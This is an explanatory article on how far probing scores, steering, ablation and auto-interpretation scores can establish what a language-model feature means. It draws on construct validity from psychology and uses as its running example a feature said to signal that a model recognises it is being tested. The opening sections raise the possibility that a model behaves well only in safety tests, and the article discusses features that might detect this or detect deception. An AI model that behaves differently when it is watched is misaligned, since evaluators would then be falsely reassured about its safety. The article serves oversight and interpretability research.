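# What probing, steering and auto-interpretation scores can and cannot show about what a feature means

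## What a feature is and what its name claims

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. Between input and output, it computes long lists of numbers that no engineer designed. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers represent. Researchers now commonly pick out a pattern in the numbers, called a feature, and give it a label such as "deception" or "French text". They support the label with scores that measure how well the feature separates one kind of text from another, how strongly the model's output changes when they amplify the feature, and how well a written description predicts where it appears.

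A feature might be labelled "the model recognises that it is being tested". Developers decide whether a model is safe to release partly by watching how it behaves in tests, and a model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out more generally, in their survey of the field *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that seeing a behaviour under test conditions does not establish how the model produces it. If the label is right, a developer could measure the feature during a safety test and discount good behaviour when the feature is strongly active, or suppress the feature and see whether the good behaviour continues. But the feature may instead respond to the stiff wording that test-writers favour. In that case, a low reading would give false reassurance that the model had not recognised the test, and suppressing the feature would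 show how the model behaves when it is less sensitive to stiff wording.

### Activations and directions

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer of computation produces a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is often in the thousands. This list is the activation, *h*, a point in a space of *d* dimensions. A direction in that space is another list of *d* numbers, *v*. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the projection *v*ᵀ*h*, which measures how far the activation lies along the direction.

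Early work studied neurons, the single entries in the list. Many neurons responded to several unrelated things, so researchers moved to directions, which can mix any number of neurons. In doing so, they assumed the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a concept can correspond to a direction. The projection onto that direction would then measure how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction would push the model's behaviour towards the concept. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and cite counterexamples in which a representation is curved or spreads over several interacting subspaces.

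Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. That definition assumes two of the things that someone checking a label has to find out. A looser and safer definition for this purpose is a direction in a model's activations, or one unit of a sparse autoencoder, that somebody says represents something.

### Sparse autoencoders

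A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that proposes thousands of directions at once. Researchers train it on the activations of the model they want to study. It works in two steps:

z = f(h)

ĥ = b + Dz

The encoder *f* turns the activation *h* into a longer list *z*, whose entries are nearly all zero. To reconstruct the activation, the decoder adds together the columns of the matrix *D*, each weighted by the corresponding entry of *z*, plus a constant *b*. The result, *ĥ*, should be close to *h*. Each column of *D* is a direction. A latent is one unit of the autoencoder, with its own direction and activation value. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used dictionaries of up to 131,000 latents in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, with fewer than 60 latents active at any one token.

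In the standard version, training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a large body of text:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of all the latents' activation values, multiplied by λ. A count of active latents would be a more direct penalty, but it provides no useful gradient for training, because changing a value from 0.31 to 0.30 leaves the count unchanged. Halving every value in *z* and doubling every column of *D* would lower the size penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, designers usually fix the length of the columns. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest values.

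Neither the reconstruction term nor the sparsity term in a sparse autoencoder's training loss measures meaning. Training favors latents that help reconstruct activations while keeping few latents active, and such a latent may match a human concept, part of one, or nothing that has a name. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats whether an autoencoder recovers a particular structure as a separate question from how sparse it is and how well it reconstructs activations.

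### Where labels come from

After training, a latent has an index number but no name. Paulo and colleagues ran their models over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they showed another language model 40 short passages with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. That model wrote a short description, which became the latent's label. They put the cost at $200 for a million latents, which is too many for people to interpret by hand.

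Researchers can also start with a concept and look for a matching feature, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. To find a direction for a model's recognition that it is being tested, a researcher might collect prompts from safety evaluations and prompts from ordinary users, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. The researcher chooses the label before computing the direction, but the subtraction picks up every average difference between the two sets of prompts, including those the researcher never thought of.

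A feature's label is a testable guess. Lamsiyah and colleagues call a feature description a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour, and they distinguish descriptions of what activates a feature from descriptions of what it contributes to the output. A short label like "being tested" doesn't make clear which kind is meant.

### How researchers score a feature

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. The most common kind computes *w*ᵀ*h* + *b*, a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, and learns the weights *w* from labelled examples. The weights are a direction, so training a probe is also a way to find a feature. Researchers score the probe on examples kept out of training. Accuracy is the share it classifies correctly at a chosen cut-off. Suppose three test prompts, the positive examples, get scores of 0.9,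 0.7 and 0.4, and two ordinary prompts get 0.6 and 0.2. The probe classifies three of the five correctly with a cut-off of 0.5, and four with a cut-off of 0.3. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Here five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Accuracy can also make a probe look better than it is when one class is rare. If 95 prompts in 100 are ordinary, a classifier that labels every prompt "ordinary" is 95% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5. Researchers can score a single latent in the same way, using its activation value in place of the probe's output.

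Steering and ablation change the activation instead of reading it. To steer, researchers add a multiple of the direction while the model is running, replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. To ablate, they remove the part of *h* along the direction, replacing *h* with *h* − (*v*ᵀ*h* / ‖*v*‖²)*v*. They then compare what the model writes with and without the edit, such as how often it remarks that it is in a test. Steering can push a feature well beyond any value it takes on ordinary text, while ablation tests whether the amount already present made a difference. To ablate a latent, researchers can set its entry in *z* to zero and subtract only its own contribution from *h*. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that replacing *h* with the whole reconstruction *ĥ* also discards everything the autoencoder failed to rebuild, which alone may change the output.

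An auto-interpretation score measures how well a scoring model can predict where a feature is active from a written description, without seeing the true activation values. In an early version, described in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote the description. GPT-3.5 then predicted the activation at every token in ten further fragments of text, five on which the feature was highly active and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true values. Paulo and colleagues turned the task into yes-or-no questions, which are cheaper to run. In "detection" the scorer judges whether a whole passage activates the feature, and in "fuzzing" it judges whether the right tokens have been marked. Chen (2026) describes two forms of scoring in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, token-by-token prediction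 and the judging of marked tokens. A high score means that the description helps one model predict a feature's activity in another.

### Four claims under one label

A label of two or three words can make at least four claims about a feature. With X for whatever the label names, they are:

- Tracking: the feature's activity rises and falls with X in the input.
- Representation: the model uses the feature as its own representation of X, so that later steps of the computation draw on it for information about X.
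- Control: changing the feature changes behaviour that has to do with X.
- Usefulness: the feature helps with some task about X, such as monitoring or filtering.

Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly distinguish between a feature predicting the sentiment of a text, steering the sentiment of the output, and mediating the model's own judgement of sentiment. They ask for a different test in each case.

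A heated house shows how some of the claims can be true while others are false. Let X be the temperature of the living room, and let the heating system stand in for the model. A thermometer on the bookshelf tracks the temperature and helps people decide whether to put on a jumper, but it is not connected to the boiler, and warming its bulb with a thumb does not change the temperature of the room. The boiler's timer tracks only the time of day, and the system does not use it as a reading of temperature. Resetting it still makes the room warmer or colder, and it keeps the house fairly comfortable in January.

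Now suppose an electrician has mounted the thermostat's sensor next to the oven. The system uses the sensor's reading as the living room's temperature, so holding a hot cup against it shuts off the boiler. But the sensor tracks the oven's heat, so the system can't keep the room warm while the oven is on. Suppose the electrician then moves the sensor to a better spot behind the plaster, where nobody in the house can read it, and adds a backup that takes over if it fails. The sensor now tracks the room and the system uses it, but cutting its wire changes nothing. Language models can have backups too, and Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that these redundant pathways can make a feature the model uses look dispensable under ablation.

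So evidence for one claim does not carry over to the others. Probe scores and the usual auto-interpretation scores bear most directly on tracking, while steering and ablation bear on control. None of these methods measures representation directly, though a phrase like "the model recognises that it is being tested" is primarily a claim about representation.

### What an anxiety questionnaire can teach

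Psychologists faced this difficulty long before language models existed, since nobody can observe a person's anxiety directly. They call such a property a construct, which *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". The paper imagines a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Researchers can use the scores to predict sweating without deciding what the test measures. If they claim that it measures proneness to anxiety, they have to consider other explanations. It might instead measure academic aspiration, and the two explanations should predict different results when the threat is to students' money. Researchers make the same kind of claim when they go from a probe's AUROC to a label. Much of what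 follows depends on the predictions that a name commits them to, which Cronbach and Meehl organise into a "nomological network".

A questionnaire in everyday medical use illustrates the other terms. *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues, 2006) introduced the GAD-7, which asks patients how often in the past two weeks they have had each of seven problems, such as trouble relaxing. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, for a total of up to 21. To check the questionnaire, the researchers needed a criterion, which is an outcome to compare the measure against. They used a telephone interview by a mental health professional who did not know the patient's score. Among 965 patients, 89% of those the interviewer diagnosed with the disorder had scored 10 or more, and 82% of the others had scored below 10. The AUROC, which researchers also use for probes,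 was 0.906.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. When patients filled in the GAD-7 again within a week, the two sets of scores agreed well (a coefficient of 0.83, where 1 is perfect). This shows that the questionnaire gives consistent scores, but it could still be consistently measuring the wrong thing.

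A questionnaire can stay consistent in a new population while detecting the disorder less well, so a user who checks only consistency can miss the change. Zhong, Gelaye and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Validity of the Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, gave a Spanish version to pregnant women in Lima. Answers to the seven questions were almost as consistent as in the American clinics, with a Cronbach's alpha (a standard index of such consistency) of 0.89 against 0.92. But the AUROC against a diagnostic interview was only 0.75, and the cut-off of 10 now identified 43% of cases. The estimate is rough because only 14 of the 946 women interviewed had the disorder, and the comparison is imperfect because Spitzer and colleagues had used a different interview.

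Agreement with a criterion does not establish what a test measures either. In the American data, the GAD-7 correlated 0.75 with a depression scale, slightly more than with two other anxiety scales (0.72 and 0.74). Spitzer and colleagues argue that it nevertheless measures something distinct from depression, because a factor analysis, which groups questions by how their answers vary together, separated the anxiety questions from the depression questions.

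The criterion used to validate a test may be no better than the test itself. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as "rigid" partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. They also note that people first judged the thermometer against their own sense of hot and cold, but later came to treat the thermometer as the better guide to temperature.

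Researchers have already applied these ideas to AI, though mostly to tests of what models can do. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure, to benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning. A criterion is harder to find for a feature inside a model. If a feature is labelled "the model recognises that it is being tested", the construct is the recognition and the measure is the feature's activation. The criterion that researchers can most easily supply is their own record of which prompts came from tests, but that record only shows where the prompts came from. A model might go through a test without recognising it, or mistake an ordinary request for a test, and a feature that measured recognition perfectly would then be counted as wrong.

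## Stating the claim and what it predicts

Cronbach and Meehl wrote for researchers who want to measure something but have no criterion they fully trust. Without one, even a near-perfect match with the available criterion can count against a measure. They give the example of a questionnaire on attitudes towards the church, which its makers checked by comparing churchgoers with other people. Similar scores in the two groups would have cast serious doubt on the questionnaire. But some people attend without enthusiasm and some believers stay at home, so a questionnaire that sorted everyone correctly by attendance would probably be measuring attendance rather than attitudes. Similarly, a feature that perfectly separates test prompts from ordinary prompts is a doubtful measure of whether the model recognises tests, unless the model recognises every test.

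Their alternative is to work out many different predictions from the claim and check those.

### The nomological network

Cronbach and Meehl argue that saying what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They call an interlocking system of such laws a nomological network. A law can connect two observable quantities, a construct with something observable, or one construct with another, and it can be a loose statistical tendency. At least some of the laws must involve observations, or the construct is not scientifically acceptable. The construct gets its meaning from its position in the network, and researchers learn more about it by adding connections or making existing ones more precise.

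Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with their imagined anxiety test. Besides the result about sweating palms, they suppose that scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The scores hardly correlate with social class or career aims. If the test measured academic aspiration instead, they should have correlated with both, so Cronbach and Meehl consider it fairly safe to drop that rival explanation.

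Cronbach and Meehl also give a real example, the "psychopathic deviate" scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Its makers derived the scale from hospital patients diagnosed as asocial and amoral. Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone and among professional actors. High scores also predicted dropping out of high school. Cronbach and Meehl think any clinician who knew the scale would have guessed these results, although they challenge the reader to describe a type of behaviour that includes both the hunters and the actors. Varied successful predictions like these are stronger evidence than a larger number of similar ones, because a rival explanation is unlikely to predict them all. Testing a feature on ten benchmarks with the same layout therefore provides little more evidence than testing it on one.

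### When a prediction fails

Suppose researchers expect the "being tested" feature to be active whenever a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, but they find the feature inactive. Cronbach and Meehl recognise three possible explanations for a failed prediction like this. Perhaps the measure is at fault, and the feature doesn't represent recognition of being tested. Perhaps the theory is wrong, and models write such remarks out of habit, with no internal state behind them. Or perhaps the experiment was flawed, and the researchers read the activations at the wrong token.

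They let the researcher choose which to pursue, but changing the theory to fit the result changes the construct, so the researcher has to test the new version on fresh data. Otherwise the revision may fit only the quirks of the first sample. They are stricter with people who want to use a test than with people developing one. A developer may reasonably suspect the theory and keep working, but a user should treat a failure in a sound study as a reason not to use the test.

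Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, connects this difficulty to the Duhem–Quine problem, in which an experiment tests several assumptions at once and a bad result does not show which one is false. Freiesleben advises suspecting the benchmark first in many cases, because methods for designing benchmarks are still immature. For features, the same reasoning usually means suspecting the label first, since it is often only a few words that another model wrote after seeing some examples.

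### From a label to a list of predictions

The first step is to turn the label into a sentence that could be false. "Being tested" might become "In layer 20 of this model, at the last token of a prompt, this direction is more active when the model has registered that the conversation is a test, whatever form the test takes, and later layers use it in producing the reply." Its author is claiming both tracking and representation, at a specific place in a particular model. For each study in their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues record the model version, the activation site, the data and how researchers selected the feature, since differences in any of these can explain why two studies disagree.

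The next step is to list rival readings of the feature, and the best place to look for them is the procedure that produced it. For a direction found by subtracting averages, every other difference between the two sets of prompts is a candidate. Safety tests contain more harmful requests and more implausible stories, and some mention testing. Many are also formatted like benchmarks, with numbered options and instructions about how to answer. Formatting is a strong rival because it explains good scores on any collection of benchmark prompts, including new ones.

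The researcher then lists what each reading predicts, preferably before running anything, and marks the predictions on which the readings disagree. Only those can decide between them. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | recognises a test) / P(result | sees benchmark formatting)

Suppose an AUROC above 0.9 on new benchmark prompts is 95% likely whether the feature represents recognition or responds to formatting. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a researcher who gets that score should be exactly as unsure as before. Now suppose the researcher rewrites a test as casual chat, and judges that the feature has an 80% chance of staying active if it represents recognition but only a 10% chance if it responds to formatting. If it stays active, even odds become 8 to 1 in favour of recognition. If it does not, they become 9 to 2 in favour of formatting. The percentages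 are guesses, but writing them down helps show which experiments are worth running.

| What researchers do | If the feature represents recognising a test | If it responds to benchmark formatting | Does the result help decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure it on the prompts that suggested the label | Active | Active | No |
| Compare new benchmark questions with everyday requests | More active on the benchmark questions | More active on the benchmark questions | No |
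| Lay out a real user's request as a multiple-choice question | Mostly inactive | Active | Yes |
| Rewrite a test as casual chat, leaving in other clues that it is a test | Still active | Inactive | Yes |
| Ask in plain prose how schools design exams | Inactive | Inactive | No, but activity would suggest a feature for the topic of testing |
| Steer with the feature during an everyday chat | The model remarks on being tested, or behaves as it does when told of a test | The reply takes on a benchmark's layout, such as a single letter | Yes, if researchers look for both effects |
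| Ablate the feature during a casually worded test | Behaviour peculiar to tests weakens | Nothing changes | Yes if behaviour changes; less clearly if it doesn't |
| Ablate formatting features in an earlier layer, on a prompt with other clues | Still active | Goes quiet | Yes |

Each of the useful predictions depends on something besides the label. The casual rewrite must keep enough clues for the model to identify it as a test, or both readings predict that the feature will be inactive. The model might also misclassify a real user's multiple-choice question as a test, in which case both readings predict activity. Researchers therefore need separate evidence of how the model classified each prompt, perhaps from asking it afterwards. They can also vary format and context independently, as in an experiment described in the next section. Ablation can miss a feature that matters if other components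 compensate for its removal, and the earlier-layer experiment requires correctly labelled formatting features.

Barez and colleagues list paraphrasing the input and changing the random seed among the ways to check that a finding is stable, but stability under paraphrase is not always a good sign. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature for a grammatical distinction should stay active when the vocabulary changes, while a feature for a particular word need not. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about people's test scores, which ought to change if the test measures a passing mood. A feature for recognising tests should stay active when a prompt is reworded but keeps the clues that it is a test, and should become less active when those clues are removed. If it is equally active in both cases, it is probably responding to something else that the prompts have in common.

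### Why the original examples prove nothing

The direction in the running example has to be more active, on average, on the test prompts that produced it. Call the average activation for those prompts *m*₁ and the average for the ordinary prompts *m*₂. The direction is *v* = *m*₁ − *m*₂, and the difference between the average projections of the two sets is

*v*ᵀ*m*₁ − *v*ᵀ*m*₂ = *v*ᵀ(*m*₁ − *m*₂) = ‖*v*‖²

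The squared length of the difference between two averages is positive unless the averages are identical. A researcher would therefore get the same result by randomly splitting 200 ordinary prompts into two groups and labeling one group "tests".

A label written from a latent's most active passages has the same weakness. If all the passages are questions from safety benchmarks, "being tested", "multiple-choice layout" and "formal instructions" fit them equally well, and checking the chosen label against the same passages shows only that it fits them. *Case Study*, an unsigned page on the Mechanistic Validity website, lists predictions for SAE features and marks this kind of evidence "circular". It suggests that a "deception" feature might just as well respond to formal language combined with negation.

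Testing a label on new examples avoids circularity, because the label's predictions can turn out to be wrong. But new questions from the same kind of benchmark can't rule out the rival explanation that the feature responds to formatting. They have the same formatting, so both explanations predict that the feature will be active on them.

### How much evidence each claim needs

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for four kinds of claim about SAE features. For the top grade of a feature description, they require hard negatives, which are examples that resemble the labelled concept but are not instances of it.

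| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the feature | Selected examples on which it is active | Correct predictions on unseen positive and negative examples | Tests with hard negatives and counterexamples that also separate the feature from similar ones |
| Prediction or diagnosis | A correlation in the training data | Good performance on held-out data against a relevant baseline | Tests of generalisation and calibration, equal access to labelled data for the baseline, and checks for confounding and leaked data |
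| A role in the model's mechanism | Features that are active together, or changes in behaviour without proper controls | A targeted intervention with the predicted effect | Changes to the input's meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other pathways |
| Control of a task | A few chosen successes | Improvement over a baseline, with other abilities checked | Comparison with equally well-tuned alternatives, plus tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

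The grades apply to a claim under stated conditions, not to a whole paper. The claim that a model *recognises* tests requires the evidence described in both the mechanism and description rows.

A grade is also less informative than the list of predictions. The description "being tested" could earn a "moderate" on unseen benchmark questions and everyday requests, even though formatting alone would explain every success. Even the top grade depends on which hard negatives are chosen. School exams and job interviews resemble safety tests in topic, but if they are all written in plain prose, they can't rule out that the feature responds to benchmark formatting. To test that, the negatives have to include ordinary requests in benchmark format.

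### The assumptions behind a causal claim

A researcher who steers with a feature and gets the expected behaviour still has to explain why the result shows how the model normally works. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, take the term "identification" from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect are expected to state the conditions under which their data would establish it. They argue that interpretability papers regularly report a good validation score without stating those conditions.

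The missing assumptions differ from method to method. Successful steering with a latent shows that the latent can affect the output, but not that the autoencoder's dictionary divides up the activations the way the model does. Lin and Liu cite Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the latents in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. If an ablation changes nothing, the model may not represent the concept, or it may spread the concept over many directions when the researchers removed only one.

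One coder examined ten papers, including well-known work on sparse autoencoders and circuits. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Five used a validation score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three did so in part. The two that kept them separate were both about how such methods fail. The papers were chosen deliberately, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field.

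In a follow-up, Lin and Liu used two coders to assess thirty papers. Depending on how the coders' disagreements were resolved, 19 or 26 papers substituted a score for assumptions. Lin and Liu again report that none had a dedicated section, but this is weak support because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract would rarely reveal such a section. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The logical point, however, doesn't depend on how many papers make the mistake.

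Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy behind it, list the assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain what would change if they were false. For an ablation of the "being tested" feature, the assumptions would include that the edit completely removes the model's recognition that it is being tested, that no backup takes over, and that any change in behaviour comes from losing that recognition and not from general damage. A researcher could test for general damage by checking whether the model does equally well on arithmetic after the edit. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, these assumptions are part of the network, so a prediction may fail because one of them is false.

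### Does a network make a measure valid?

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. They therefore think researchers should study the process by which the attribute affects the score, rather than follow Cronbach and Meehl in studying its relations with other attributes.

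The argument is fuller in Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (online 2017). If a network contains only two facts about intelligence, that it correlates positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminal behaviour, many other things also fit that description. Physics may have theories detailed enough to pick out one quantity, but Borsboom sees none in psychology. Even a very high correlation does not show which quantity is being measured. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning may rise and fall together perfectly, because both depend on the strength of the discharge and its distance, but a microphone does not measure light. Benchmark formatting and test recognition could likewise rise and fall together across a whole set of prompts.

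Borsboom treats validity as a property of a test and validation as the work of finding out whether the test has it. He still uses the nomological network, but only for validation. A match between theory and data supports the theory, and a mismatch is a sign that something is wrong.

On the inferential account, which the psychologist Samuel Messick proposed in 1989 and Michael Kane later refined, validity depends on whether evidence and reasoning support a particular interpretation or use of a score. A "being tested" feature might be good enough for choosing which transcripts a person should read, but not nearly good enough for declaring a model safe. This is a sensible way to think about decisions, but Freiesleben objects that it does little to define the construct, and notes that Kane also thought theoretical constructs usually need a network. Borsboom objects more bluntly to treating usefulness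 as validity. A well-known intelligence test comes in a heavy box that would be useful for hitting people on the head, but that use has no bearing on whether the test measures intelligence.

Freiesleben defends using networks for benchmarks of what language models can do. The causal account requires an attribute such as reasoning to exist inside the model, and Freiesleben doubts that anyone can yet show this. A network lets researchers say what they mean by reasoning without first settling whether it exists there. They would start from an established theory of human abilities, in which reasoning correlates with working memory and is largely independent of emotional intelligence, and check whether models' scores show the same pattern. This is easier to do with models than with people, because researchers can easily run dozens of benchmarks on the same models, while psychologists struggle to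 give the same people dozens of tests. Freiesleben answers Borsboom's complaint about correlations by arguing that a causal structure would produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition for such a structure.

This defence only partly applies to features. Researchers can run many tests on a feature, and they can edit the model between its input and its output, which psychologists can rarely do with people. But they can't stay neutral about what exists inside the model, because the label "the model recognises that it is being tested" is a claim about what exists there. Freiesleben considers whether interpretability could supply the evidence of inner attributes that the causal account requires, and finds the results so far fragmentary and mostly narrow, such as mechanisms for particular places or for addition. Someone validating a feature can't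 rely on such evidence anyway, because the feature is itself the evidence being tested. The causal account therefore better states what has to be true, while the network is more useful for choosing experiments.

The causal account needs adjusting if the model really uses a feature to represent that it is being tested. The feature is then part of the model's recognition of the test, whereas a thermometer's reading is separate from the temperature that causes it. The relevant causal links are from clues in the prompt to the feature, and from the feature to what the model does.

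### Is there enough theory about deception?

Borsboom calls the networks psychologists usually have "nomological sketchwork". Cronbach and Meehl admit as much, and say that nobody will know precisely what anxiety is until they know all the laws involving it. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with networks, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes giving up nomological networks and instead judging theories by how well they explain things.

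"Deception" is an especially hard label to test. In one common sense, to deceive is to say something one believes to be false so that somebody else will believe it. A feature for deception in that sense should be active when a model misleads a user and inactive when it makes an honest mistake or writes a villain's lines in a play. But to tell a lie from a mistake, researchers need to know what the model believes, and a measure of belief needs validating just as much as a measure of deception. Researchers may also define deception differently. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and one who includes repressed hostility. The evidence that convinces one of them that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the other that it doesn't. Similarly, a feature that is active on every false statement, including honest mistakes, would fit the label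 for a researcher who means "falsehood" by "deception", but not for one who means "intent to mislead".

A model's recognition that it is being tested is somewhat easier to study, because researchers can add or remove clues, tell the model outright that it is in a test, and compare its behaviour with and without that information. They still don't know whether recognition comes in degrees, lasts through a long conversation, or differs from a general suspicion that a story is made up.

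Even a sketchy network can rule out some readings. Without a complete theory of deception, researchers can still tell that a "deception" label is wrong if the feature is equally active on honest sentences containing "not". But a sketchy network can't show that only one reading remains, which is Borsboom's point about intelligence. When two readings make the same predictions on everything researchers can test, they should limit the label to what both readings support. For example, evidence from a single benchmark can support the label "active on multiple-choice safety questions".

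## What probing accuracy shows

Researchers usually start by showing that a feature tracks the property in its label, most often by reporting a probe's score on held-out examples. Suppose a probe separates prompts that test the model from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.97 on held-out examples. The activations must then contain something that differs between the two sets of prompts, and a weighted sum of the activations is enough to detect it. It could be the model's recognition that it is being tested, or anything else that distinguishes these particular prompts.

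A probe has to be tested on prompts it wasn't trained on. If an activation has 4,096 entries and there are only 200 training prompts, a linear probe can fit almost any labels perfectly, even random ones. A good score on new prompts shows that the probe found a real pattern. But if the new prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts, the score doesn't show which pattern it found.

High probing accuracy does not show that the model uses the information. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) points out that researchers train the probe after the model, without regard to what the model does with its activations. He describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on examples that all had the same value of a linguistic property, so tracking the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those models'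 activations. Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network are causally linked to a concept. Even an accurate probe's weights can poorly predict what happens when researchers edit the activations.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe may also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They then made up a control task with the same 45 labels, in which each word in the vocabulary got a label at random. If "cat" drew the label for adverbs, it counted as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Most words in new sentences also occur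 in the training sentences, so memorising helps on held-out text too. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A small neural network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its extra tenth of a point on the real task is therefore weak evidence that it extracted more grammar from ELMo. With a hidden layer of 10 units, the network scored 97.2% on the real task and its selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

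Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes there rely on it more. They also ran an untrained network on ELMo's basic word vectors, and a linear probe on its output scored 96.3%, even though the network had not been trained on how words combine.

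*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task with random part-of-speech labels. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

A more serious limit is that a probe can have high selectivity while relying on a correlated cue. Barez and colleagues go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Suppose a probe for "being tested" detects only benchmark formatting. It does well on the real labels, because the tests are formatted and the ordinary requests are not, and badly on random labels, because formatting doesn't predict them. Its selectivity is therefore high, even though it doesn't measure whether the model recognizes that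 it is being tested.

The original control is even less informative for whole prompts. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to extend them to sentences. Unlike words, most prompts appear only once in a dataset, so memorising one prompt's random label doesn't help a probe predict the next. With two equally common labels, almost any probe will have a control accuracy of about 50% on held-out prompts. A probe that is 97% accurate on the real task then has a selectivity of about 47 points, whatever information it uses.

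Researchers can instead design a control to test a particular alternative explanation for a probe's performance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning would produce a successful result when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by using position alone. One control therefore shuffled the success labels only among activations at the same position, which preserved the relation between position and success but removed any other relation between the activations and success. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so position alone does not explain their performance.

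The equivalent control for "being tested" would shuffle the labels among prompts with the same format. In the usual data, every benchmark-formatted prompt is a test and every casual prompt is an ordinary request, so shuffling within each format changes nothing and selectivity is exactly zero. No analysis of these prompts can show whether the probe detects testing or format, so the researcher needs different prompts.

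### How much the wording gives away

A classifier trained only on text can show how easily a dataset can be sorted by its wording. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained one on word counts from a standard set of 400 prompts that several groups have used to score "being tested" directions. The test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the others are real user requests. Word counts alone gave an AUROC of 0.993, while length alone gave 0.595. The words that distinguished the two groups included "choice" and "choices" for tests, and "write", "message" and "me" for requests. The word-count classifier was trained on this set's labels, whereas the published directions came from other prompts, so comparing their scores would be unfair. The result does show that any direction correlated with format or source could separate the set.

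Noël also built directions with no meaning. One published method takes 204 questions, measures how the activations differ between two versions of each, and averages the differences. Noël gave each difference a random sign before averaging and left the rest of the method unchanged. The published score was the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, and even a meaningless direction does fairly well at its best layer. Across four models and two prompt layouts, the scrambled directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For the largest model, they averaged 0.220 and 0.203, higher than the published score of 0.190, which would have looked respectable compared with zero.

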